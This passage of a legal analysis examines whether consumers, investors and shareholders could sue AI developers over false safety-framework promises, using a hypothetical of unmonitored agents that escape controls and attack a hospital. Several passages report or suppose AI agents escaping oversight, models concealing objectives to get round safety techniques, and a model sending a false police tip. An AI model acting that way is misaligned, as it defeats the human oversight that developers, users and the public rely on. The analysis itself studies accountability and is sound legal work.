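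The plaintiff must have received the statement in some way. In *De Bouse v. Bayer* (2009), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a suit by a woman who had taken a cholesterol drug but had never seen or heard anything from the manufacturer about the drug's safety.

A bigger obstacle is *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), about an insurer that specified cheaper parts for car repairs. The Illinois Supreme Court held that breaking a contractual promise is not by itself consumer fraud. It also treated the insurer's reference to "quality replacement parts" as puffery. An Illinois subscriber should therefore argue that the developer misdescribed its current staffing, rather than that it broke a promise.

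### What the subscriber could recover

The subscriber has paid $1,200 over six months. In California, that payment counts as lost money for the purpose of suing if she wouldn't have subscribed without the false promise. This rule follows from *Kwikset*, the case about misleading "Made in U.S.A." labels. The California Court of Appeal applied it in *Hansen v. Newegg* (2018) to a shopper who bought computer parts because of fake discounts.

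Being allowed to sue doesn't entitle her to a full refund, because she had six months' use of a model that worked. Courts usually measure her loss as the price premium, which is the difference between what she paid and what the service was worth without the monitoring. Her lawyers would hire an economist to estimate it, typically by surveying customers about how much they'd pay for plans with different features.

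If the survey puts the value of round-the-clock monitoring at 2% of the price, she has overpaid by $4 a month, or $24 in total. A class of 300,000 similar subscribers in California would have overpaid by $7.2 million. But the survey could also show that most customers wouldn't pay anything extra for monitoring.

After the smokers in *Tobacco II* won on standing, a trial judge found that Philip Morris had misled people about the health benefits of light cigarettes. The judge still awarded no restitution, because the smokers hadn't proved that the cigarettes were worth less than they'd paid for them, and an appeal court agreed in 2015.

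The amounts vary by state. For a subscriber in each state with the same $24 loss, the ordinary awards would be:

| Statute | Measure | Award |
|---|---|---|
| UCL and FAL (California) | Restitution of the overpayment | $24 |
| CLRA (California) | Actual damages, sometimes punitive damages too | $24 or more |
| Section 349 (New York) | Actual damages or $50, whichever is greater | $50 |
| Section 350 (New York) | Actual damages or $500, whichever is greater | $500 |
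| Consumer Fraud Act (Illinois) | Actual damages, sometimes punitive damages too | $24 or more |

New York's minimum damages awards could make a class action expensive for a developer. If the class included 100,000 subscribers in the state, awards of $50 each would total $5 million, five times the maximum penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act. At $500 each, the total would be $50 million. New York courts don't allow class actions for these minimum awards, but the US Supreme Court held in *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010) that federal courts can hear them.

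In *Montera v. Premier Nutrition* (2024), a federal jury found that New Yorkers had lost about $1.5 million on a drink falsely sold as a treatment for joint pain. The judge awarded $8.3 million, or $50 for each unit sold. The Ninth Circuit accepted the per-unit calculation but told the judge to reconsider whether the total was large enough to violate due process.

A plaintiff must prove some injury to get the minimum award. In *Small v. Lorillard* (1999), New York smokers sought refunds because tobacco companies had hidden how addictive nicotine was. The state's highest court refused because the smokers hadn't claimed that the deception had raised the price of cigarettes or that smoking had harmed their health. A New York subscriber would therefore have to show at least a small price premium to claim the $50 or $500.

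### California's law against suits that chill speech

California's anti-SLAPP law, section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, lets defendants ask a judge to strike out a lawsuit at an early stage if it targets speech on a public issue. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". If the law covers the speech, the plaintiff has to show a probability of winning for the case to continue. The motion normally pauses the exchange of evidence, and a plaintiff who loses the motion must pay the defendant's legal fees.

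This could be a serious problem for the subscriber, because AI safety is a public issue and the developer has the staffing records that would prove her case. But in 2003 the legislature, worried that companies were misusing the law against consumers, exempted some suits against sellers. The exemption covers suits over factual statements a seller made about its own business, if it made them to promote sales or while delivering its services and aimed them at customers or people likely to influence customers.

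The exemption closely follows the *Kasky* test, so the same facts would probably decide both. A monitoring claim on a pricing page should be exempt. If the subscriber can rely only on the framework, the developer can argue that it wrote the document for regulators, so the exemption doesn't apply. She would then need good evidence from the start, such as news reports about the empty desk or an admission by the company.

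### Arbitration clauses and public injunctions

Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. The US Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law generally makes such clauses enforceable even when they rule out class actions. If the developer's terms contain one, the $7.2 million class claim becomes 300,000 separate claims for $24, and hardly anyone would bother to bring one. (The hospital has no contract with the developer, so it can't lose its right to go to court this way.)

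California makes an exception for public injunctions, which are orders that mainly protect the general public from future violations. Sharon McGill sued Citibank over its marketing of a plan she had bought to cover her credit card payments if she lost her job. Her contract sent every claim to arbitration and barred the arbitrator from granting relief to anyone else. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a company can't make a customer give up, in every forum, the right to seek a public injunction under the UCL, FAL or CLRA. The Ninth Circuit decided in *Blair v. Rent-A-Center* (2019) that federal arbitration law doesn't override this rule.

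An order to stop the ads for monitoring that doesn't exist fits the definition of a public injunction well because it would protect anyone who might subscribe later, but a refund for past subscribers doesn't fit it. The subscriber could therefore have to arbitrate her $24 claim while a court hears her request for the injunction. If the contract allows the arbitrator to grant public injunctions, even that request may have to go to arbitration.

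As with an order to follow the framework, though, the developer could obey by withdrawing the promise instead of staffing the desk.

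## Securities fraud claims by investors

A subscriber who believed the promise of round-the-clock monitoring might recover $24. An investor who bought 1,000 of the developer's shares at $100 has lost $12,000 now that they trade at $88, and she can sue under federal securities law. Her claim doesn't depend on the TFAIA, so it doesn't matter who may enforce that act. The disclaimers in the New York and Illinois laws don't affect her either, because a state can't take away a federal claim.

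An investor has two main ways to sue. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote in 1942, bans fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule doesn't mention private suits, but a federal court implied a right to sue in 1946 and the Supreme Court later accepted it. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 expressly lets buyers sue over a false registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public.

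To win under Rule 10b-5, the investor must prove four main things:

1. **A material misstatement:** the company said something false or misleading that a reasonable investor would probably have considered important.
2. **Intent or recklessness:** the speaker knew the statement was misleading or recklessly disregarded the truth.
3. **Reliance:** she bought the shares because of the statement.
4. **Loss causation:** she lost money because the truth came out.

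Investors can prove reliance much more easily than subscribers can. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a presumption of reliance for investors who buy shares in an efficient market, on the theory that the price already reflects the company's public statements. An investor who buys at that price therefore relies indirectly on the company's safety framework, even if she has never read it.

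Section 11 requires less proof but covers fewer statements and usually a smaller loss:

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement that investors could be expected to use | Only the registration statement |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | None for the company; directors and underwriters have a defense if they investigated reasonably |
| Who can sue | People who traded while the statement distorted the price | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement |
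| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The company must disprove it |
| Loss measured from | The price paid | The price paid, but never more than the offering price |

The TFAIA exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the company is still liable for them under Section 11.

### When a framework is a statement to investors

Rule 10b-5 also covers statements made outside SEC filings. Courts have applied it to press releases since the 1960s, and in 2008 the SEC reminded companies that the antifraud rules also cover their websites. A developer would still object that it wrote its framework for regulators and the public rather than for investors.

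*In re Carter-Wallace* (1998) largely answers that objection. Investors sued over medical-journal advertisements for an epilepsy drug. A federal appeals court in New York held that advertisements aimed at doctors could support a Rule 10b-5 claim if stock analysts used them to value the company. The investors eventually lost because they couldn't show that the company knew of the drug's dangers when the advertisements ran. Analysts who follow an AI company have at least as much reason to read its framework, since a serious accident could drive away customers or bring new regulation.

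A Section 11 claim must be based on the registration statement. A safety framework on a company's website is part of that statement only if the filing repeats it or incorporates it by reference, meaning that the filing declares the framework to be part of it. Companies that print their web address in a prospectus usually add that the site's contents are not included.

If the developer's registration statement says only "we have published a safety framework", the investor has no claim, because the statement is true. If it says "as our framework describes, our staff monitor agents around the clock", she can challenge the statement about monitoring. Registration statements for later share sales can include more documents, because established companies often use a short form that incorporates their annual reports.

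Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 also benefit if the company repeated a statement from its safety framework in a securities filing. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the company's annual and quarterly reports, so they can't easily claim that a statement in one of them was the safety team's responsibility.

### Codes of conduct and checkable claims

Developers will compare their frameworks to corporate codes of conduct, and investors have had little success suing over those. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned in August 2010 after an internal investigation found inaccurate expense reports connected with a contractor who was a close friend. Hurd had publicly championed the company's code of conduct, and shareholders argued that his behavior made his statements about it false. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit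 upheld the dismissal of their suit. The court regarded the code as aspirational because it set out how the company wanted people to behave without guaranteeing that they would.

The court added that SEC rules effectively require companies to publish such codes, so publishing one shouldn't count as a promise that nobody will break it. A developer could make the same argument about a framework that California requires it to publish. But the TFAIA penalizes a developer that breaks its framework, while the SEC's rules don't penalize a company whenever an employee breaks its code. An investor therefore has more reason to think a framework describes what the company does than to think a code does.

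*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) concerned a health insurer's statements about legal compliance. Cigna had said in its code of ethics that employees must act with integrity, and in its annual reports that it had established policies and procedures to comply with Medicare's rules. In January 2016, regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. A federal appeals court in New York called the code "a textbook example" of puffery. It also found the statements in the annual reports too tentative and general to mislead anyone, partly because Cigna had paired them with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

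The example developer's promise is much closer to the one in *SEC v. SolarWinds*. SolarWinds sold network-management software to companies and government agencies. In December 2020, it disclosed that hackers had planted malicious code in its updates, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value in two days. Since 2017, the company had posted a "Security Statement" for customers on its website, saying that it restricted employees' access to systems and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had given administrator rights to employees who didn't need them and that some of its passwords were very weak.

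In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed. He treated the statement as part of the information available to investors, although the company wrote it for customers. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security in general terms.

A judge who followed this reasoning would probably let the claim over round-the-clock monitoring go forward if the investor also pleaded the other elements. Staffing records can show whether someone was watching, just as system records can show who had administrator rights.

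The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. It came from a trial judge on a motion to dismiss, and no appeals court reviewed it because the SEC dropped the case in November 2025. The SEC said its decision to drop the case didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The SEC also had an easier task than a private investor, since it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. But SolarWinds' shareholders had already sued in Texas, where a judge refused to throw out their case in 2022, and the company settled with them for $26 million.

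Investors have also sued over promises about physical safety. An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published low accident rates, which shareholders said were inaccurate. A federal judge let their suit proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. The case suggests that a company can't safely rely on the puffery defense when it backs up a general boast with figures.

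A real framework can contain several kinds of statement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of its main safety policy, calls itself a "voluntary framework" and has separate parts on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports. The recommendations would give an investor little basis for a lawsuit because they resemble a code of conduct. The roadmap concerns the future, so the company could raise a separate defense. The risk reports are the most promising basis because they can contain statements about what the company has already tested or installed.

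She would also need to find the version in force when she bought her shares. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 to meet the TFAIA, so she would have to specify which document she claims the company violated.

### Opinions and plans

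A careful developer might write "we believe our monitoring is effective" instead of "we monitor our agents around the clock". The Supreme Court addressed such statements of belief in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks.

Under *Omnicare*, an opinion can be false if the speaker didn't hold it or if it contains a false fact, but not just because it turns out to be wrong. It can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

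A developer could mislead investors by saying "we believe we comply with our framework" when nobody has checked. An investor would reasonably assume that someone had checked records such as the staffing schedule. If the safety team had checked and made an honest mistake, the statement would probably not support a fraud claim.

Plans have stronger protection because a 1995 federal law created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which include management's plans for future operations. In private suits, the safe harbor covers a statement if the company identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, so recklessness isn't enough.

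The federal safe harbor for forward-looking statements could cover a developer's promise to have weekend staff in place by March, but not a statement about its current staffing. If a sentence mixes the two, the safe harbor protects only the part about the future, the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Quality Systems* (2017).

Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public, from the safe harbor. A developer that promises future monitoring in its IPO prospectus therefore can't use the safe harbor for that promise, but it could if it made the same promise in a later quarterly report. For the prospectus, it could still rely on "bespeaks caution", an older court-made doctrine under which specific warnings can prevent a prediction from supporting a fraud claim.

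Under Rule 10b-5, saying nothing is less risky for a company than making any of these statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule's ban on misleading statements doesn't make a company liable for a pure omission, meaning one that doesn't make its other statements misleading. Section 11 is stricter because it also creates liability for omitting facts that the law required the company to include.

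### Warnings about things that have already happened

Public companies must describe the main risks of investing in them, and they usually write that a harmful event "could" happen. That wording can mislead investors if the event has already happened.

In March 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of up to about 500,000 users. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, although those factors described privacy failures as something that might occur. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that the reports could be misleading, and the company later settled for $350 million.

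Two years later, the same court applied this reasoning to Facebook, which had warned that people could misuse its users' data after it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the misuse hadn't yet damaged its business, so the risk it described hadn't occurred. The court rejected that argument in *In re Facebook* (2023). The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without a decision.

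Some courts disagree. A federal appeals court in Ohio has treated risk factors as statements only about the future, and Engelmayer found SolarWinds' warnings adequate even though two customers had already reported suspicious activity. But most large developers are based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions apply.

Suppose the example developer's annual report warned that its agents "could escape our controls if our monitoring were to fail", when its monitoring was already failing every weekend because nobody was there. The investor could then challenge the warning as well as the framework. A developer could try to defend a vague framework by pointing to its warnings, but a warning that treats an existing gap as hypothetical is a weak defense.

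### Who knew that the desk was empty

Most of these arguments fail under Rule 10b-5 if nobody responsible for the statement knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was false. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the investor's complaint must allege facts that make an inference of intent or recklessness at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

The developer could easily have broken this promise without meaning to mislead anyone. Perhaps the safety team wrote it expecting to hire weekend staff, a manager left the positions out of the budget, and the executives who approved the framework never heard about it. That would be careless, but the Ninth Circuit requires recklessness so serious that it resembles intent.

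The investor's claim would be stronger if the same person had approved the promise and controlled the staffing. In the SolarWinds case, Judge Engelmayer let the fraud claim proceed against both the company and Timothy Brown, a senior security executive. The SEC alleged that Brown was responsible for the Security Statement and knew about the weaknesses. A head of safety who signed the framework in January and a weekday-only schedule in February would be in a similar position. Emails asking for weekend staff would also help the claim, as would large share sales by executives who knew about the gap.

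If the false statement appeared in the registration statement, the investor wouldn't have to prove any of this against the company under Section 11.

### How much of the $12 fall counts

Suppose investors bought 50 million shares at $100 after the developer published its framework, and still held them when the news came out. Their combined loss is:

50 million shares × $12 = $600 million

That is 600 times the TFAIA's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. But $600 million is a ceiling, and they would have to prove several things to get near it:

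- The promise was already false when each of them bought.
- It kept the share price higher than it would otherwise have been.
- The whole $12 fall came from the truth about monitoring, or from a danger that the false promise had hidden.
- The shares didn't soon recover.

Investors can't recover damages for shares they sold before the truth came out. In *Dura v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price isn't a loss in itself, because the buyer may resell at an inflated price while the truth is still hidden.

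The third point is the hardest. Shareholders would be unhappy about an attack on a hospital even if the monitoring desk had been fully staffed, because the company would still face lawsuits and regulators. Suppose news of the attack came out on Monday and the shares fell from $100 to $91. On Thursday, a newspaper reported that the desk had been empty, and the shares fell to $88. Thursday's $3 fall, or $150 million across 50 million shares, is clearly connected to the broken promise.

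The investors would argue that they should recover Monday's $9 too, because the attack was the kind of event the promise had led them to think unlikely. Courts sometimes accept this theory, usually called materialization of the risk. The developer would argue that the loss should be measured by how far the shares would have fallen if it had announced weekday-only monitoring at the start. If they would have fallen by only $1, buyers overpaid by $1 a share, and their loss from the false promise would be $50 million.

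A later rebound in the share price also limits damages. Federal law caps Rule 10b-5 damages at the difference between the price paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth emerges. If the shares averaged $94 over that period, investors who had paid $100 could recover at most $6 per share, and the maximum total damages would fall to $300 million.

The developer would also try to rebut the presumption of reliance by showing that the promise did not affect the share price. The investors could answer that a false statement can affect a price by keeping it from falling, even if the statement never raised it. Goldman Sachs overcame that argument in a case about general statements such as "our clients' interests always come first". Its shares had fallen on news that regulators were investigating it for allegedly misleading clients. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts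 to consider how generic the statements were, and in 2023 an appeals court ended the class action because the statements matched the specific bad news too loosely. A promise of weekend monitoring would be a closer match for a report that nobody monitored at weekends.

Section 11 damages could be much smaller in the example. Suppose the developer had sold its shares to the public at $90 and repeated the promise in its registration statement. An investor who later paid $100 on the stock exchange would measure her loss from $90, so with the shares at $88 she could recover at most $2 a share. The developer could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused the fall.

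Few securities class actions reach trial. Those that survive a motion to dismiss usually settle, often for less than a tenth of what the plaintiffs' experts say investors lost. A settlement at 5% of the $600 million ceiling would be $30 million, which is a little more than SolarWinds paid and 30 times the TFAIA's maximum penalty for one violation.

### Which developers have public shareholders

Until recently, no company whose main business was developing frontier models traded on a stock exchange. Alphabet and Meta have traded publicly for years, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so an AI safety failure would have to be very serious to lower their share prices by 12%.

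SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November with a larger offering. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. OpenAI remains private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

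OpenAI's current investors can still use Rule 10b-5, which covers private share sales. But they can't point to an efficient public market to prove reliance, so each would need to show that it had considered the false statement. A venture fund that asked about agent monitoring before investing could do that fairly easily.

If every share in Anthropic's offering qualified for a Section 11 claim, investors could recover up to $1.127 billion for each dollar the price fell below the $83 offering price because of a false registration statement. But the shares opened 34% above the offering price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), or at about $111. A 12% fall from there, as in the example, would leave them at about $98, which is still above the offering price, so even investors who had bought at the highest price would have no Section 11 damages.

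Investors could also have trouble tracing their shares. The Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that a Section 11 plaintiff must have bought shares issued under the registration statement she says was false. Proving this is simple while only those shares are trading, but becomes difficult once early investors and employees begin selling unregistered shares on the same market. Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia. The buyers can't sue under Section 11 over those shares because Anthropic didn't register them.

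### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 registration statement became public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions without human intervention. The 10 November amendment kept the warning about insurance that the nonprofits cite in their suit against five developers.

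Some of the warnings are close to the facts of the example case. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company warned that misaligned behavior during this internal use could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". It also acknowledged that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives. It added that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

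These warnings make a fraud claim harder, because an investor can't easily say that Anthropic hid the danger. The admission about safety techniques is especially useful to the company, since it describes something that has already happened. The warning about models escaping their controls describes this only as a possibility, so after *Alphabet* and *Facebook* an investor would ask whether it had already happened. Platkin LLP says that a false tip to the Philadelphia police came from one of Anthropic's models, but the press had reported it two weeks before the S-1 came out, so Anthropic could argue that investors already knew about such incidents. An incident that the company had found internally and didn't disclose would be far more dangerous for it in court.

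Commentators disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest any company has made when going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, investors might have a claim based on a half-truth, but they would have to explain how 94 pages of warnings left them too optimistic.

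The safeguards described in Anthropic's IPO filing could matter more than the warnings, because readers can check safeguards against what the company does. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, but not to slowing development unless the rest of the industry does too. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) focuses on what the filing shows about who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. If a company's registration statement says that a safety officer can stop a release, but the chief executive overrules every attempt, investors could challenge that description under Section 11 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

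### Whether investors have sued

As of early December 2026, no investor appears to have sued a frontier developer for securities fraud over its safety framework or other statements about AI safety. Shareholders have, however, sued companies for exaggerating what their AI products can do, as in a 2025 case about delays to Apple's improved version of Siri.

The closest suits over safety come from plaintiffs other than investors. The nonprofits that want to stop five developers from building more capable AI are not suing as shareholders. In June, a former xAI engineer claimed that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). That is an employment claim, but an employee who warned managers about a problem could be a valuable witness for investors trying to prove what those managers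 knew.

The lack of investor suits is unsurprising because Anthropic has been public for barely two weeks and its shares rose on their first day. Securities lawyers generally wait for a sharp fall in the share price, then look for earlier statements contradicted by the news behind the fall. A published safety framework gives them a list of statements to check.

SpaceX has tried to make these suits much harder to bring. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes terms in SpaceX's IPO that send shareholder disputes to arbitration and the Texas Business Court and prohibit investor class actions. No court has tested the terms, and lawyers expect challenges. If courts uphold them, someone who lost $12 a share on 100 shares would have to pursue $1,200 alone and would probably give up. A pension fund with a million shares would have $12 million at stake and could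 easily afford to arbitrate. If enough large investors arbitrated, SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate proceedings over the same statement.

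## Shareholder suits against directors for failed oversight

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, claiming that they harmed it, whereas an investor who sues for securities fraud claims that the company deceived her. In the example case, the developer has lost customers and may have to pay the hospital, the patient, the state and its own investors. Those losses are the company's, so any money recovered from the directors goes to the company.

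Suppose the developer has 500 million shares and recovers $50 million from its directors' insurers, or 10 cents a share. An investor who lost $12,000 on 1,000 shares would gain about $100, and only if the share price reflected the payment. However, she wouldn't have to prove that anyone made a false statement or that she relied on one.

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, even if its offices are elsewhere. The hypothetical developer in the example is a Delaware corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI are.

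### Getting past the board

The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it, and directors rarely vote to sue themselves. A shareholder must therefore either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Since *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021), asking is futile if at least half of the directors couldn't consider the request impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholder must allege specific facts showing this, usually before she can question anyone under oath.

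A suit can fail under this rule even when some directors behaved very badly. If the developer has ten directors and only the three on its safety committee knew about the empty desk, the other seven can decide whether to sue. The shareholder would lose unless at least two of the seven were too close to the three to judge them fairly.

### The duty to oversee

Delaware's oversight duty takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996), a suit against the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors can break the duty in two ways:

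- They make no good-faith effort to set up a system that would tell the board about the company's central risks.
- They have a system, learn from it that something is wrong, and consciously ignore the problem.

Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most large Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages for it. Chancellor William Allen, who decided *Caremark*, called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and for two decades very few of these suits survived a motion to dismiss.

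The Delaware Supreme Court made claims of failed oversight more realistic in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. According to the opinion, Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce after a listeria outbreak in early 2015. Three customers died. The court let a shareholder's claim proceed because Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received worrying reports that, as far as the minutes showed, never reached the board.

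The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that this defense failed because a company can comply with routine rules without its board monitoring safety at all. Directors of an AI developer that has published its framework and filed its reports on time could lose for the same reason.

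Two years later, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied *Marchand* to the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, which had killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Zurn treated airplane safety as "mission critical" for Boeing, as food safety had been for Blue Bell. Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk in general, but its charter didn't mention airplane safety, and management told the board about safety only when it chose to.

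After the first crash, in October 2018, the board's first call about it was optional for directors. In February 2019 the directors formally postponed any investigation of their own, and the second plane crashed weeks later. Zurn held that the shareholders could pursue both kinds of oversight claim, one alleging that the board had no system for monitoring safety and the other that it had ignored the warning from the first crash.

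She also found unusually direct evidence of bad faith. After the second crash, one director emailed another to propose that the board spend a whole meeting on quality. He later recalled that at another company where both had served, every board meeting had opened with product safety. The second director then falsely told the press that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash. Zurn concluded from this that he knew what the board should have been doing.

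The case settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, according to AP's *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the shareholders, calls it the largest cash settlement of a *Caremark* claim in Delaware's courts. *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) puts the crashes' cost to Boeing at $22.5 billion, so the settlement covered only about 1% of it. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation or safety experience and to give employees a way to raise concerns, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*.

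### Whether AI safety is central enough

For a company whose main product is a frontier model, the safety of that model is probably as central as airplane safety is to Boeing. Anthropic warns of existential risk in its share-offering document, and three states now regulate frontier model safety. The argument is weaker for a company that earns most of its money from advertising, although a large company can have more than one critical risk. A developer might also say that weekend staffing in an internal test is a detail for managers. That is true of the schedule, but how the company contains its agents is important enough that the board should ask about it.

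A total lack of oversight will be rare, though, because the TFAIA requires a framework to describe the internal governance that puts it into effect. Most large developers will therefore have some reporting system to show a judge, and Boeing's later history suggests how much that may help directors. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that the same court dismissed a second oversight suit, over a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024. By then Boeing had had a board committee on airplane safety for almost five years, so it was much harder to argue that the directors had never tried to oversee safety.

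The remaining claim is that directors ignored a warning. Zurn observed that Boeing's board needed no internal system to learn of a plane crash, because it was in the news. AI companies' directors now have similar news. Platkin LLP alleges that after the July attack on Hugging Face, reports emerged of developers investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible attacks and losses of control. A director can hardly claim not to know that agents escape. But a warning about the industry isn't evidence that a particular company has left its safety work unstaffed.

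Courts can be strict about what counts as a warning. In *Rojas v. Ellison* (2019), shareholders argued that J.C. Penney's settlement of a consumer suit over misleading sale prices should have alerted its directors to continuing violations. The court dismissed their claim, as Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) describes.

### When a broken promise becomes knowing lawbreaking

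Delaware law also forbids directors to knowingly have the company break the law, even if the board's reporting system is excellent and they honestly think lawbreaking will make the company more money. Courts normally defer to directors' business judgments, but they don't treat a decision to break the law as one. Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in a 2011 case that followed the Massey Energy mine explosion.

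Until 2026, a safety framework was a voluntary promise, so a board that decided to stop monitoring at weekends was making a business decision about staff, though perhaps an unwise one. The TFAIA made the published promise binding. If directors know that the framework promises weekend monitoring, know that nobody works weekends, and change neither the framework nor the schedule, they are acting in bad faith by knowingly letting the company break the law.

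Besides suing for securities fraud, SolarWinds' shareholders brought a derivative suit against its directors over the 2020 hack. They alleged that the full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity in about two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke any law. He thought the board's oversight was poor, but poor oversight of a business risk wasn't bad faith. If an AI developer violates the TFAIA, its shareholders can point to the kind of legal violation that was missing from the SolarWinds suit.

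Glasscock had allowed a claim based on knowing illegality in *Kandell v. Niv* (2017). FXCM, a currency broker, told customers they couldn't lose more than they had deposited, although a federal regulation barred brokers from making that guarantee. When the Swiss franc jumped in January 2015, FXCM was left with losses of more than $200 million. The regulation was so clear, and the guarantee so central to FXCM's business, that Glasscock could infer that the directors knew they were allowing a violation.

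A promise of human monitoring at all hours is about as clear as that regulation, but a director could sincerely believe that automatic alarms satisfied a vaguer promise of "appropriate oversight." Even with the clearer promise, a lawyer might have advised the directors that an engineer on call counts as human monitoring. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers and advisers, so that advice could defeat the claim even if it was wrong.

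#### The small penalty

A director might ask why a court should care about a violation that carries a penalty of at most $1 million. If weekend staff would cost $2 million a year, a company looking only at those numbers would pay the penalty, just as a delivery company might budget for parking tickets.

Delaware law forbids directors from making this calculation. A court might overlook parking tickets, but paying the TFAIA's penalty doesn't give a company permission to leave dangerous agents unwatched. The board could instead have lawfully changed the framework and published its reasons. The small penalty does help the directors by making it more believable that nobody told them about the violation.

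The shareholder faces a harder problem if the board could lawfully have dropped the promise on Friday and left the monitoring desk empty on Saturday. The directors will then say that the illegality didn't cause the loss, because the agents would have attacked the hospital anyway. She would answer that the court should compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had kept its promise. She could add that few boards would want to announce an end to weekend monitoring. This answer is reasonable, but no Delaware court appears to have considered it for a rule that a company can rewrite for itself.

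### A framework that gives the board a job

Some frameworks may assign duties to the directors themselves. Suppose the developer's framework adds that "the board reviews a report on agent monitoring every quarter". If four quarters pass without a report, the directors can't blame a manager, because their own inaction put the company in breach of its framework. They would also struggle to say they didn't know about this duty, at least if they had approved the framework.

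The promise of quarterly review would help an attentive board just as much. Directors who read four quarterly reports and asked questions about them have an oversight system, so a plaintiff who claims they never tried to oversee the company will lose. The promise creates legal risk mainly for a board that then skips the reviews.

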